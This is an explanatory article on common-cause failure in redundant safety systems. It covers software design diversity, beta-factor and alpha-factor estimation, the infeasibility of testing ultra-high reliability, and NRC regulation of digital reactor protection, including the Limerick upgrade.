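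The guarantee also applies only to systems in which one working version is enough, such as a shutdown system that either channel can trigger. Littlewood and colleagues warn that in a 2-out-of-3 vote, using different methods can make failure more likely. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of hard input, and versions written with method A handle only kind 1, those written with B only kind 2, and those written with C only kind 3. Three versions written with method A would fail on two-thirds of the hard inputs. A vote among one version of each would fail on all of them, because two versions are always wrong. If one correct version were enough, the mixed group would handle every hard input.

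Experiments have found gains from forced diversity, but no general rule for obtaining them. Van der Meulen found that mixing C, C++ and Pascal added little to the reliability of a pair. The only striking difference was in loops that count from one number to another, where Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes and C and C++ programmers made many. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, found that some combinations of differences did much better than leaving diversity to chance. But the gains varied so much between problems that even "the more diversity the better" did not hold as a general rule.

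### Where shared difficulty comes from

Ambiguous or incomplete specifications are a major source of these shared failures. Bishop reviews a German experiment with reactor shutdown software in which such specifications accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. An acceptance test based on the same specification is unlikely to catch what the specification leaves out.

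Teams may read the same ambiguity differently and so make different mistakes. In the Project on Diverse Software, all the faults that remained in the finished programs came from the requirements specification. Five affected only one of the three versions, and two affected two versions.

Unusual cases, like the reversed numbers in the contest, are another source of shared failures. Programmers forget some of these cases, and others strain several parts of a program at once. In NASA's navigation experiment, two quite different mistakes in handling faulty sensors caused failures together because both tended to have an effect when a sensor's status changed.

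The structure of the problem can make failures coincide even when the mistakes inside the programs are independent. Suppose an output should be 1 if any of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly evaluates one condition as true still gives the correct output if another condition really is true, so the mistake causes a failure only when the correct output is 0. Bishop compares this to a shutter that the input opens in both programs at the same time. If the correct output is 0 on 1% of inputs, joint failures are about 100 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's missile problem contains many such combinations of conditions, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

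Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that teams also share education and reference books. If a standard textbook contains a poor method for some calculation, teams on different continents may all use it.

Project managers create further links between teams when they give them all the same answers, but correcting the specification also removes a likely cause of shared faults. Salako and Strigini therefore argue that some communication may give a more reliable system than either complete isolation or no diversity at all. They also show that deliberately linking the projects can sometimes work better than isolating them, for example by using one team's difficulties to decide where the other puts extra effort.

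### When the specification is wrong

If a specification clearly demands the wrong action, every team that follows it will fail on the affected inputs, so the difficulty of those inputs is 1 or close to it. An ambiguous specification leaves some chance that one team will read it correctly.

If the specification is wrong for one input in 10,000, the error adds about 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, whether the system uses one version, a pair or a vote among a hundred. Better programmers do not help, because they follow the specification more faithfully and produce what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification".

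Shared data can have the same effect. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for a satellite catalogue that computed its results in two ways to check one against the other. Both paths imported the same table of status codes, so no input could make them disagree about what a code meant, even though some of the meanings in the table were wrong. The errors were found on a second pass through the data, partly by reading the catalogue's own definitions.

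Bishop proposes making the channels differ in function, as in the IAEA's example of a plant that shuts down when either pressure or temperature reaches its limit. Each limit needs its own requirement, and a mistake in one need not appear in the other. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this reduces shared failures of sensors and actuators, but see no reason to assume that design faults are independent. The people who write the two requirements may both misunderstand how the plant behaves in the same rare condition.

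### What the average leaves out

The model explains why failures coincide but rarely predicts how often they will in a new system. Measuring the difficulty of even one input requires many versions of the program, but a real project has only two or three. With three versions, an input of difficulty 0.1 causes no failures 73% of the time.

The inputs that matter most may also be too rare to appear in tests. Suppose one input in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.5 and all others have a difficulty of zero. A single version fails on 5 inputs in a million, and a second version also fails in half of those cases. A test with 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of including a hard one. If it doesn't, the testers see no variation in difficulty.

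The formula also describes the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write, whereas an engineer has to judge one particular pair. In the example with one hard input in a hundred, a difficulty of 0.1 could arise in two ways:

- Each version fails on its own random tenth of the hard inputs. Almost every pair then fails together on about 1 input in 10,000.
- One team in ten overlooks the hard inputs entirely, and the other nine handle them all correctly. In 99 pairs out of 100, at least one version is always right. In the remaining pair, both versions fail on all the hard inputs, or 1 input in 100.

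Both cases have the same difficulty function and the same average. In the second, however, nearly every customer gets a system that never fails, while one in a hundred gets one that fails ten times as often as the average single program. Eckhardt and Lee warned against judging the model by a single pair of programs, just as two heads in a row do not show that a coin is biased. For the same reason, the model cannot show that a particular pair is safe.

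## How can the chance of a joint failure be estimated?

The difficulty model rarely yields a figure for a particular system. Reliability engineers get one for pumps, valves and other hardware by counting how many past failures affected a single unit and how many affected several.

### The beta factor

The simplest method goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. It separates the share β of a channel's failures that also disable its redundant partners (the beta factor) from the rest, which affect that channel alone. If each channel fails to respond to a demand with probability *q*, and either channel is enough, a pair fails with a probability of about

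*P*(both fail) = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the probability that both channels fail independently is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as if all failures were independent.

| Identical channels, any one of which is enough | Failures per billion demands if independent | Failures per billion demands with β = 5% |
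|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50,900 |
| 3 | 1 | 50,001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 50,000 |

A third channel reduces the failure rate by less than 2%, and a fourth makes practically no difference. Halving β almost halves the failure rate. An engineer who can afford either a third pump or a fireproof wall between the first two may well do better with the wall.

### Groups of three or more

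The beta factor model considers only failures of single components and of the whole group, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software. It therefore cannot represent a shared cause that disables only part of the group, such as a bad batch of bearings that stops two of four pumps.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further channel. β becomes the probability that the cause of one channel's failure also disables at least one other. If it does, γ is the probability that it disables at least two others, and δ continues the series. Take three channels with *q* = 0.001, β = 5% and γ = 40%:

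- A shared cause disables all three with probability βγ*q* = 0.00002.
- A shared cause disables one particular pair with probability ½β(1 − γ)*q* = 0.000015. (The half is there because each channel has two possible partners.) There are three such pairs, which gives 0.000045.

Shared causes therefore make a 1-out-of-3 group fail on 20 demands in a million and a 2-out-of-3 group fail on 65. The plain beta factor gives 50 for both, which overstates the risk for the 1-out-of-3 group and understates it for the 2-out-of-3 group.

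The alpha-factor model counts events instead of failed channels. If *n*(*k*) is the number of events in which exactly *k* of the *m* components failed, then

α(*k*) = *n*(*k*) ÷ [*n*(1) + *n*(2) + … + *n*(*m*)]

Suppose plants with pairs of pumps report 1,000 failure events, of which 989 stopped one pump and 11 stopped both. Then α(2) is 1.1%. Those 11 events account for 22 of the 1,011 pump failures, so β is 2.2%. Analysts like alpha factors because they can calculate them directly from event records.

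### What the nuclear records show

The example is close to a real value. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α(2) of 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start in US nuclear plants. The figure comes from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, analysts find common-cause failures by searching plants' reports to the NRC and equipment failure records, and use the most recent 15 years of data. The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange collects similar records from several countries.

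The share of failures that are joint depends on the cause. For the same pumps, joint failures make up 1.5% of failures due to design, 1.9% of those due to human actions and 3.5% of those due to the environment. The share also depends on the component. The values analysts use for strainers before adding recent data are two to three times higher than the general ones. This makes sense because redundant strainers often filter the same dirty water.

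Joint failures are becoming too rare to give a precise estimate from counts alone. The database contains 164 events, including partial failures, for 1997 to 2001, but only 13 for the four years from 2017 to 2020. The whole group failed completely in only two of those 13. If such events occur at random, a count of two is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per four-year period. The decline does not show that β has fallen, because β would be unchanged if single failures had become rarer at the same pace.

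Analysts use judgement to make up for the lack of data. If one pump has seized and its neighbour has a worn bearing, they must decide how far that counts as a joint failure. When they apply an event from a plant with four pumps to a plant with two, they must estimate how many of the two would have failed. They also combine the event counts with a prior, an estimate based on older or broader data. Ma and colleagues report that replacing the general prior with one for each type of component, while keeping the events the same, lowered the estimates for pumps and generators by 10% to 70%. For valves, the change ranged from a 20% decrease to a 100% increase.

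Analysts must also decide which components could fail together. The NRC warns that uncertainty about this grouping can lead them to overestimate joint failures and can affect decisions based on the results.

### Scoring a design with a checklist

Most chemical plants and factories have no comparable database. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives their engineers a checklist instead. A design earns points for measures such as routing the channels' cables separately, using different technologies, and having different people maintain the channels at different times. Frequent automatic tests earn extra points because they may reveal a shared cause after it has disabled one channel but before it disables the next.

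For a pair, the total score sets β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. The 2010 edition halves these values for a 1-out-of-3 group and multiplies them by 1.5 for a 2-out-of-3 group, a difference that the plain beta factor does not account for.

The checklist makes engineers look for shared causes, which may be more useful than the number it produces. The points come from engineering judgement. A logic unit gets a β of 1% if it scores 70 but 2% if it scores 69, so one disputed point can double the estimated rate of joint failures.

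### Why software has no beta factor

The checklist covers only random hardware faults. For a design fault in identical copies of a program, β is 100%. If the programs were written separately, β could have almost any value. In one pair from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the worse program failed every time the better one did, while the programs in other pairs failed almost independently of each other.

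Hardware engineers can pool the records of many similar pumps, but records of programs are harder to pool. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody has a way to measure how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system. A development method's good record is also weak evidence that the next system built with it will be reliable enough. If an assessor had no prior opinion of the method, and it has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

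Software does not wear out, so testing it under extra stress cannot speed up its ageing. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, but a program that handles the number 100 correctly may fail on 50. Moving the same functions into hardware doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit of equal complexity can contain just as many design mistakes.

The NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to study whether plants' operating experience could provide figures for common-cause failures in digital control systems. The laboratory had not finished the study by July 2026.

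### A million years of testing

Engineers could avoid all these assumptions by testing the complete system until they knew its failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take. Their system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures.

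| Copies on test | Average time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, the engineers would have seen only one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate accurately.

A test without any failures is also informative, but not very. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an assessor with no prior opinion should conclude from it. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance that the system survives for a further time *t* is

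*P*(survives *t*) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A computer that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 1 in 100 chance of failing in the next ten. It must run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion. The 28 million hours that the A330 and A340 had flown by 2011 are less than 3% of that. An assessor who starts with a strong belief in the system needs less testing, but then the claim that it is reliable rests mainly on that belief.

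Finding and correcting faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Debugging tends to remove the most troublesome faults first, so each later correction takes longer and achieves less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total test time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from another program, which had six known faults, to the failure rate required for an airliner. Testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

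Simulators can run many tests faster than real time. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. But the result then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and the program that checks the answers is correct. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checking program overlooks a certain kind of failure, a billion successful tests do not remove that doubt.

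The two also object to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A shutdown system that receives rare, separate demands is much easier to test than a flight computer that runs continuously. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the shutdown system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

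### Why tests cannot establish independence

Engineers can test each channel separately, but they can use the results to estimate the chance of a joint failure only if they know how to combine them. Butler and Finelli show that engineers can't learn this from testing.

Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. Suppose instead that two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often. A year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the versions are independent.

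Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence in fairly unreliable programs, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at the level of reliability that airliners need. A more elaborate formula doesn't help, because the system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together. Any formula needs that joint failure rate, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

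### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems In Which One Channel*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The case arose from the protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. Its required failure rate was no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

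A channel as simple as the secondary system might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail to perform its safety function, however long it operates. (They leave random hardware failures aside.) An assessor cannot be certain of this, but can estimate the probability *p*(B) that the simple channel is imperfect. If the complex channel fails on a demand with probability *p*(A), then

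*P*(system fails) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B)

The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows which demands an imperfect simple channel would fail on. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. What remains is the probability that the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives, so a failure of the complex channel does not make the fault more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

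Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of the simple channel, one of which is imperfect, and the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. In the worst case, the imperfect version fails on exactly the same demands as the complex channel. The other 999 versions never fail, so the system fails on one demand in a million, averaged over all 1,000 versions.

Suppose instead that every version of the simple channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. In the worst case, they all fail on the same demands as the complex channel, and the system fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would again give one in a million, which this time would be too low by a factor of 1,000. That calculation ignores the effect of hard demands, whose worst case is already included in the product with *p*(B).

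The one-in-a-million figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about the system. The system a plant installs either never fails or may fail as often as 1 demand in 1,000.

### What the product leaves out

The formula assumes that the assessor knows *p*(A) and *p*(B). In practice, both are estimates, and evidence against one can also weaken the other. For example, if the complex channel fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the designers of the simple channel may have misunderstood it too.

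Suppose an assessor thinks the designers are equally likely to have understood the reactor well or badly. If they understood it well, *p*(A) is 0.0002 and *p*(B) is 0.002. If they understood it badly, the values are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10 in a million. But multiplying within each case gives 0.4 and 32.4 in a million, which average 16.4 in a million.

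Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for everything that could defeat both channels, including mistakes in the safety requirements:

*P*(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*(A) × *p*(B)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*(A) and 1 in 100 for *p*(B), which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduces both *p*(A) and *p*(B) to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total stays just above 1 in 100,000. The total cannot fall below *C*, just as the beta factor limits how low the estimate for identical pumps can go, and the value of *C* is also a judgement.

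*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents a method that does not require the two beliefs to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*(A) is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*(B) is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The conclusion is valid, but it sets no limit on how often the system might fail if the remaining 15% doubt is justified, and a reactor operator has good reason to worry about that possibility.

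Estimating *p*(B) is the hardest part. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but admit that nobody had experience of making such estimates. Records of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting them. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. If the simple channel fails even once in its final testing, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole channel.

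### Simple monitors on aircraft

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to aircraft, where a simple monitor can watch a complex computer and raise an alarm if the computer behaves unsafely. The monitor can also raise false alarms. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor rejected these readings as physically implausible and wrongly registered a data bus failure, which triggered an automatic reset.

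The monitor had met its specification, so it could have been perfect in that narrow sense. The weak point was the assumption that a high roll rate means a faulty data bus, which is reasonable in normal flight but wrong in a stall. Littlewood and Rushby treat such an assumption as more or less reliable, not as perfect or imperfect, because its accuracy changes with the situation. The argument for multiplying the two probabilities therefore does not cover this assumption.

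## What do regulators require against common-cause failure in software?

Regulators have to accept or reject safety-critical software even though nobody can measure how often redundant copies of it will fail together. Nuclear regulators mostly assume that the copies do fail together and ask what else would protect the plant. Aviation regulators put more weight on how carefully the manufacturer developed the software.

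### Four divisions, one platform

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as water level, pressure and power. When one of these quantities passes a limit, the system inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction. Related systems start emergency cooling pumps and close valves that isolate the reactor. Many plants give these systems four channels, which the nuclear industry calls divisions.

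The Limerick Generating Station in Pennsylvania is changing how it combines the signals from its divisions. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which approves the plant's new digital protection system, describes the old logic as "one-out-of-two-taken-twice". It sorts four channels into two pairs and acts when at least one channel in each pair calls for action. For most functions, the new logic is a 2-out-of-4 vote. Four channels can form six different pairs, and the two arrangements compare as follows:

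| | One-out-of-two taken twice | 2-out-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose loss prevents action | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs whose false calls cause action | 4 | 6 |

A division calls for a shutdown by cutting the power to a set of valves, so a dead power supply has the same effect as a call. In the new system, a watchdog timer also makes a division call for a shutdown if the division's processor stops running on schedule. These measures work well when a part breaks, but they don't help if the processors in all four divisions run on schedule and make the same mistake.

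Relays and analogue circuits can contain design mistakes too. But in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper asking the NRC's commissioners to change their policy, Dorman (2022) considers such mistakes less of a concern because analogue systems have no software and cannot combine as many functions. A digital platform may run the shutdown, cooling and isolation functions on the same type of processor with the same operating system, so one mistake can affect several functions as well as all four divisions.

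Testing alone can rarely rule out a hidden design fault. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, allows the agency's reviewers to rely on testing alone only if the tests cover every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. Only very simple devices can meet this standard. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations, which a machine running 1,000 tests a second could cover in 17 minutes. Testing every sequence of two combinations would take 35 years, and every sequence of three would take 37 million years.

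### How the US policy developed

Concern about common-cause failures is older than digital protection systems. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, asked manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for common-mode failures.

Two years later, it published the General Design Criteria that still apply to US plants. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent the loss of the protection function, but does not specify how much is enough. The introduction to the criteria requires applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" and states that the agency had not yet suitably defined some of the specific requirements. Other rules are more definite. Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, with different design principles.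 A rule from the 1980s requires boiling-water reactors to have a second way of inserting the control rods, diverse from the normal one.

The NRC began to receive applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s, and in 1993 its commissioners adopted a four-point position on them. They classed common-mode failures of such systems as "beyond design-basis", a category for events too unlikely for designers to plan for fully. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones they use for ordinary accidents. The agency's staff had also wanted hardwired controls in the control room, but the commissioners called such details "highly prescriptive" and approved them only as general guidance, according to a later NRC document.

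The commissioners revised the four points in May 2023:

| Point | 1993 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess | Assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity | The same, in proportion to the risk |
| 2. Analyse | Use best-estimate methods | Use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach or both |
| 3. Respond | Provide a diverse means if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function | Prevent or mitigate the failure, or show that it is not risk significant; otherwise provide a diverse means |
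| 4. Keep manual control | Provide independent and diverse displays and controls in the control room | The same, or another approach that is as safe |

### The four points in practice

Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, all of which must fail before the public comes to harm. The first point requires applicants to find out which layers a shared software failure could defeat. The reactor shutdown system needs a detailed assessment, while a control-room chiller needs a less rigorous one because operators can control the temperature in other ways and shut down the plant if necessary.

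For the second point, an applicant who uses best-estimate methods takes each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a broken pipe or a turbine trip, and assumes that the digital system fails at the same time. The analysis can start from realistic temperatures, pressures and power levels, and need not add a second, unrelated accident. For the more common events, the radiation dose from any release must not exceed 10% of the guideline that the NRC uses for choosing reactor sites. For rare accidents, the dose must not exceed the full guideline, and the containment must remain intact.

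Applicants must also consider software that acts when no action is called for. The NRC warns that this can be worse than no action. If one division of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays falsely show that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

Under a risk-informed approach, applicants estimate how much a shared failure would increase the frequency of serious accidents. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a failure, so Dorman expected applicants to use a deliberately pessimistic value. Suppose a certain event occurs once in 1,000 years and the plant's other equipment would fail to cope with one in 1,000 such events. Even if the digital system failed every time, its failures would add only one core-damage accident in a million years, about the threshold below which the NRC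 considers an increase very small in its general guidance on risk. If the event occurred every year, the same failure rate would add one accident in 1,000 years, and the applicant would need a much better backup.

This calculation makes no allowance for good programming. Dorman wrote that the staff could not approve claims that design techniques make a shared failure less likely in the most safety-significant systems, because there was too little experience to quantify the techniques' effect.

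Under the third point, applicants can rule out a shared failure by building enough diversity into the digital system, by testing a simple device exhaustively or by justifying some other method. Diverse parts must not share power supplies, memory or communication links whose failure could defeat the safety function, or maintenance tools that could affect both parts. There is a method for scoring diversity, but the NRC says that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

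If applicants cannot rule out the failure, they can show that something else would deal with it in time, such as an existing system, a new one or the operators. The backup does not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, but it must be reliable enough and unlikely to suffer the same failure.

The fourth point covers the functions that operators most need to control by hand. For existing reactor types, these typically include stopping the nuclear reaction, removing heat, keeping enough coolant in the reactor and sealing the containment. The manual controls can be digital as long as the failure of the main system is unlikely to disable them.

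### The argument over diversity

The main change in 2023 was to the third point. Previously, an applicant had to provide a diverse means whenever a postulated shared failure could disable a safety function. The NRC now requires one only if the failure is risk significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

Dorman argued that digital design and risk analysis had matured enough to allow this flexibility. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wanted to apply risk analysis to the fourth point as well. The staff refused because operators would need independent controls to take over if the digital system failed. The commissioners partly sided with the industry. Their edits in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* limited the fourth point to "risk-informed critical safety functions"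 and let applicants propose a different approach. They also tightened the third point slightly, so that the assessment "must" rather than "may" show that the plant can deal with the failure. The commissioners told the staff to complete the new guidance within a year, according to NRC staff slides.

Delaying modernisation reduces safety if it keeps ageing equipment in service. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) reports that the industry remained reluctant to modernise reactor protection systems even after the NRC had streamlined its review process. Companies saw regulatory and financial risks in being the first to use that process for such a critical system.

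The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* records that the NEI also objected to parts of the draft guidance. One passage asked for independent confirmation that an applicant's hazard analysis was "correct and complete" if the applicant relied on something other than diversity or testing. The NEI argued that this went beyond the reasonable assurance the NRC accepts for other accidents. The NRC staff replied that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of common-cause failures, so an applicant who reduces diversity must provide more confidence in the design. The final guidance dropped the request for independent confirmation and asks for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete".

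The NEI also complained that the guidance pushes applicants to assume that the software will certainly fail, or is very likely to. Combined with pessimistic assumptions about fires, this could skew the results. The criticism is fair, because overestimating one risk can draw money away from a larger one. But the lower probability that the NEI prefers would have no measurements to support it, and Butler and Finelli's calculations show why testing cannot supply them.

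The new policy's weak point is that it allows designs to rely on measures other than diversity. Reviewers must decide whether a design technique is adequate without knowing how often systems that use it fail.

### One binding sentence

Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance for reviewers, and applicants do not have to comply with it. In December 2025, the NRC proposed adding an explicit requirement on common-cause failure to its regulations by adopting a newer engineering standard, IEEE 603-2018. The 1991 edition in the current regulations has no clause on the subject.

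In *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), the NRC proposes to make only the first sentence of the new clause, 5.16, binding. That sentence requires designers to address any common-cause failures that could "degrade or defeat the safety system function", whether or not they originate in software, but it does not require diversity or any other particular remedy. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause as guidance because its list of methods omits some options the commissioners approved in 2023. The proposal would therefore make the duty to address these failures explicit but change little about how applicants fulfil it.

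The comment period closed on 17 February 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gave 30 October as the planned publication date for the final rule.

A much broader proposal followed in July 2026. The NRC's announcement (2026) highlighted changes to construction, emergency planning, quality assurance, siting, licence renewal and fuel, but none specifically about digital control or common-cause failure. The proposal would let applicants use risk-informed alternatives in their safety analyses, which might indirectly affect how they assess software failures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the final version for February 2027. The NRC treats the adoption of IEEE 603-2018 as a separate project, but has warned that its wider reforms could bring further revisions.

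### Limerick's main and diverse systems

The NRC (2026) announced on 5 January that it had approved the digital upgrade of Limerick's two boiling-water reactors, more than three years after the first application. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* quotes the agency as saying that Limerick is the first operating plant with permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. The owner, Constellation (2026), puts the cost at $167 million.

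The new Plant Protection System takes over the shutdown, emergency cooling and isolation logic, and uses Westinghouse's Common Q platform in all four divisions. A separate Diverse Protection System uses another platform, Ovation, which also runs the plant's normal controls. The operators' shutdown buttons are hardwired and bypass the Common Q software.

Constellation analysed what would happen if a software fault disabled every automatic function of the Common Q system during each event in the plant's safety analysis. Twelve events needed no action from that system. In about two dozen others, automatic functions elsewhere in the plant were enough. For one fault in the feedwater control, operators also had to open individual relief valves by hand. Where the analysis relied on operators, they had at least ten minutes before they needed to act.

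The company also analysed ten kinds of spurious action, such as an unwanted start of the emergency cooling. It assumed that a software fault would affect the same group of functions in all four divisions but not other groups, because those run on separate processors. This assumption is reasonable for a mistake in the program for one function, but less convincing for a mistake in the operating system, which all these processors share.

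Using Ovation for the backup also has a drawback, because a fault in that platform could disturb the normal controls and disable the Diverse Protection System at the same time. The plant would then depend on the Common Q system, which is the reverse of the case in Constellation's main analysis.

### The module that both systems need

Limerick's main and diverse systems both send their commands to pumps and valves through the same type of device, the component interface module. If the two systems give different commands, the module determines which has priority. Each module contains a programmable logic chip rather than a microprocessor, but a design fault in the chip could still affect every module. Operators could still insert the control rods, which do not depend on the modules. But neither protection system could start the emergency cooling, nor could the operators start it from the control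 room.

Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the diverse system fails on one in 100 of those occasions. Both then fail on one demand in 100,000. If a design fault disables all the modules on one demand in 10,000, the total rises to 11 in 100,000, of which the modules account for ten. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the failure rate of such a fault. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the modules would belong in the term *C*, which no improvement to either channel can reduce.

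Constellation argued that the modules had no hidden design fault. It relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Simulations in 2015 exercised every branch of the chip's logic, according to the company, and further simulations in 2025 exercised every combination of inputs.
- A verification tool checked that the tested logic matched the circuit on the chip.
- Engineers tested the finished module with the equipment around it.
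- A failure analysis examined what each component on the module's circuit boards would do if it broke.

The NRC's reviewers accepted this evidence only in part. Constellation called the module simple, but the reviewers assessed it as a complex device. They found that the simulations could test some requirements only partially and others not at all, and that the 2025 tests had left out some inputs. The tests of the finished module used expected inputs, so they could not show how it would respond to unexpected ones. The reviewers concluded only that the testing had "substantially reduced" the likelihood of a shared failure.

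They therefore also relied on self-diagnostics to alert the operators to a failed module, and on existing procedures for working around it, some of which require actions outside the control room. The reviewers judged the operators' actions feasible and reliable and concluded that the plant met all four points of the policy.

The diagnostics are strong evidence against an unnoticed broken part but weaker evidence against a design fault. For example, each module compares the outputs of two redundant cores, but if both contain the same faulty logic, they make the same mistake and the comparison finds nothing. The system also alerts operators when a pump or valve does not respond to a command. This check can catch a design fault, but perhaps only when the plant needs the equipment. The approval therefore depends heavily on operators having enough time to act.

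The approval also left some work on physical common causes unfinished. The reviewers noted 68 anomalies in the electromagnetic interference tests and 51 differences between the production hardware and the test specimens. Constellation must complete further earthquake, environmental and interference tests before it restarts each reactor with the new system.

### Reliability limits in Britain and Finland

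In a joint position paper, nuclear regulators from several countries, including Britain and Finland, call for extreme caution with any claim that a single computer-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For redundant systems in general, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation normally accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, and it expects a more cautious figure for a complex or novel system.

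Such limits often make a second system necessary. Suppose an event that needs a shutdown occurs once in ten years and the operator can claim only one failure in 10,000 demands for the computer system. The reactor would then fail to shut down once in 100,000 years. If the target is once in ten million years, a second system must work at least 99 times out of every 100 that the first fails. Improving the first system would not help, because the operator could not claim credit for the improvement.

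At Sizewell B in England, the second system uses magnetic logic instead of software. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland has a hardwired backup for its digital protection system. The designers of the EPR, Olkiluoto 3's reactor type, added a safety system without computers while seeking approval in Britain, after the regulator raised concerns about the original design. Limerick's diverse system, in contrast, is another computer system.

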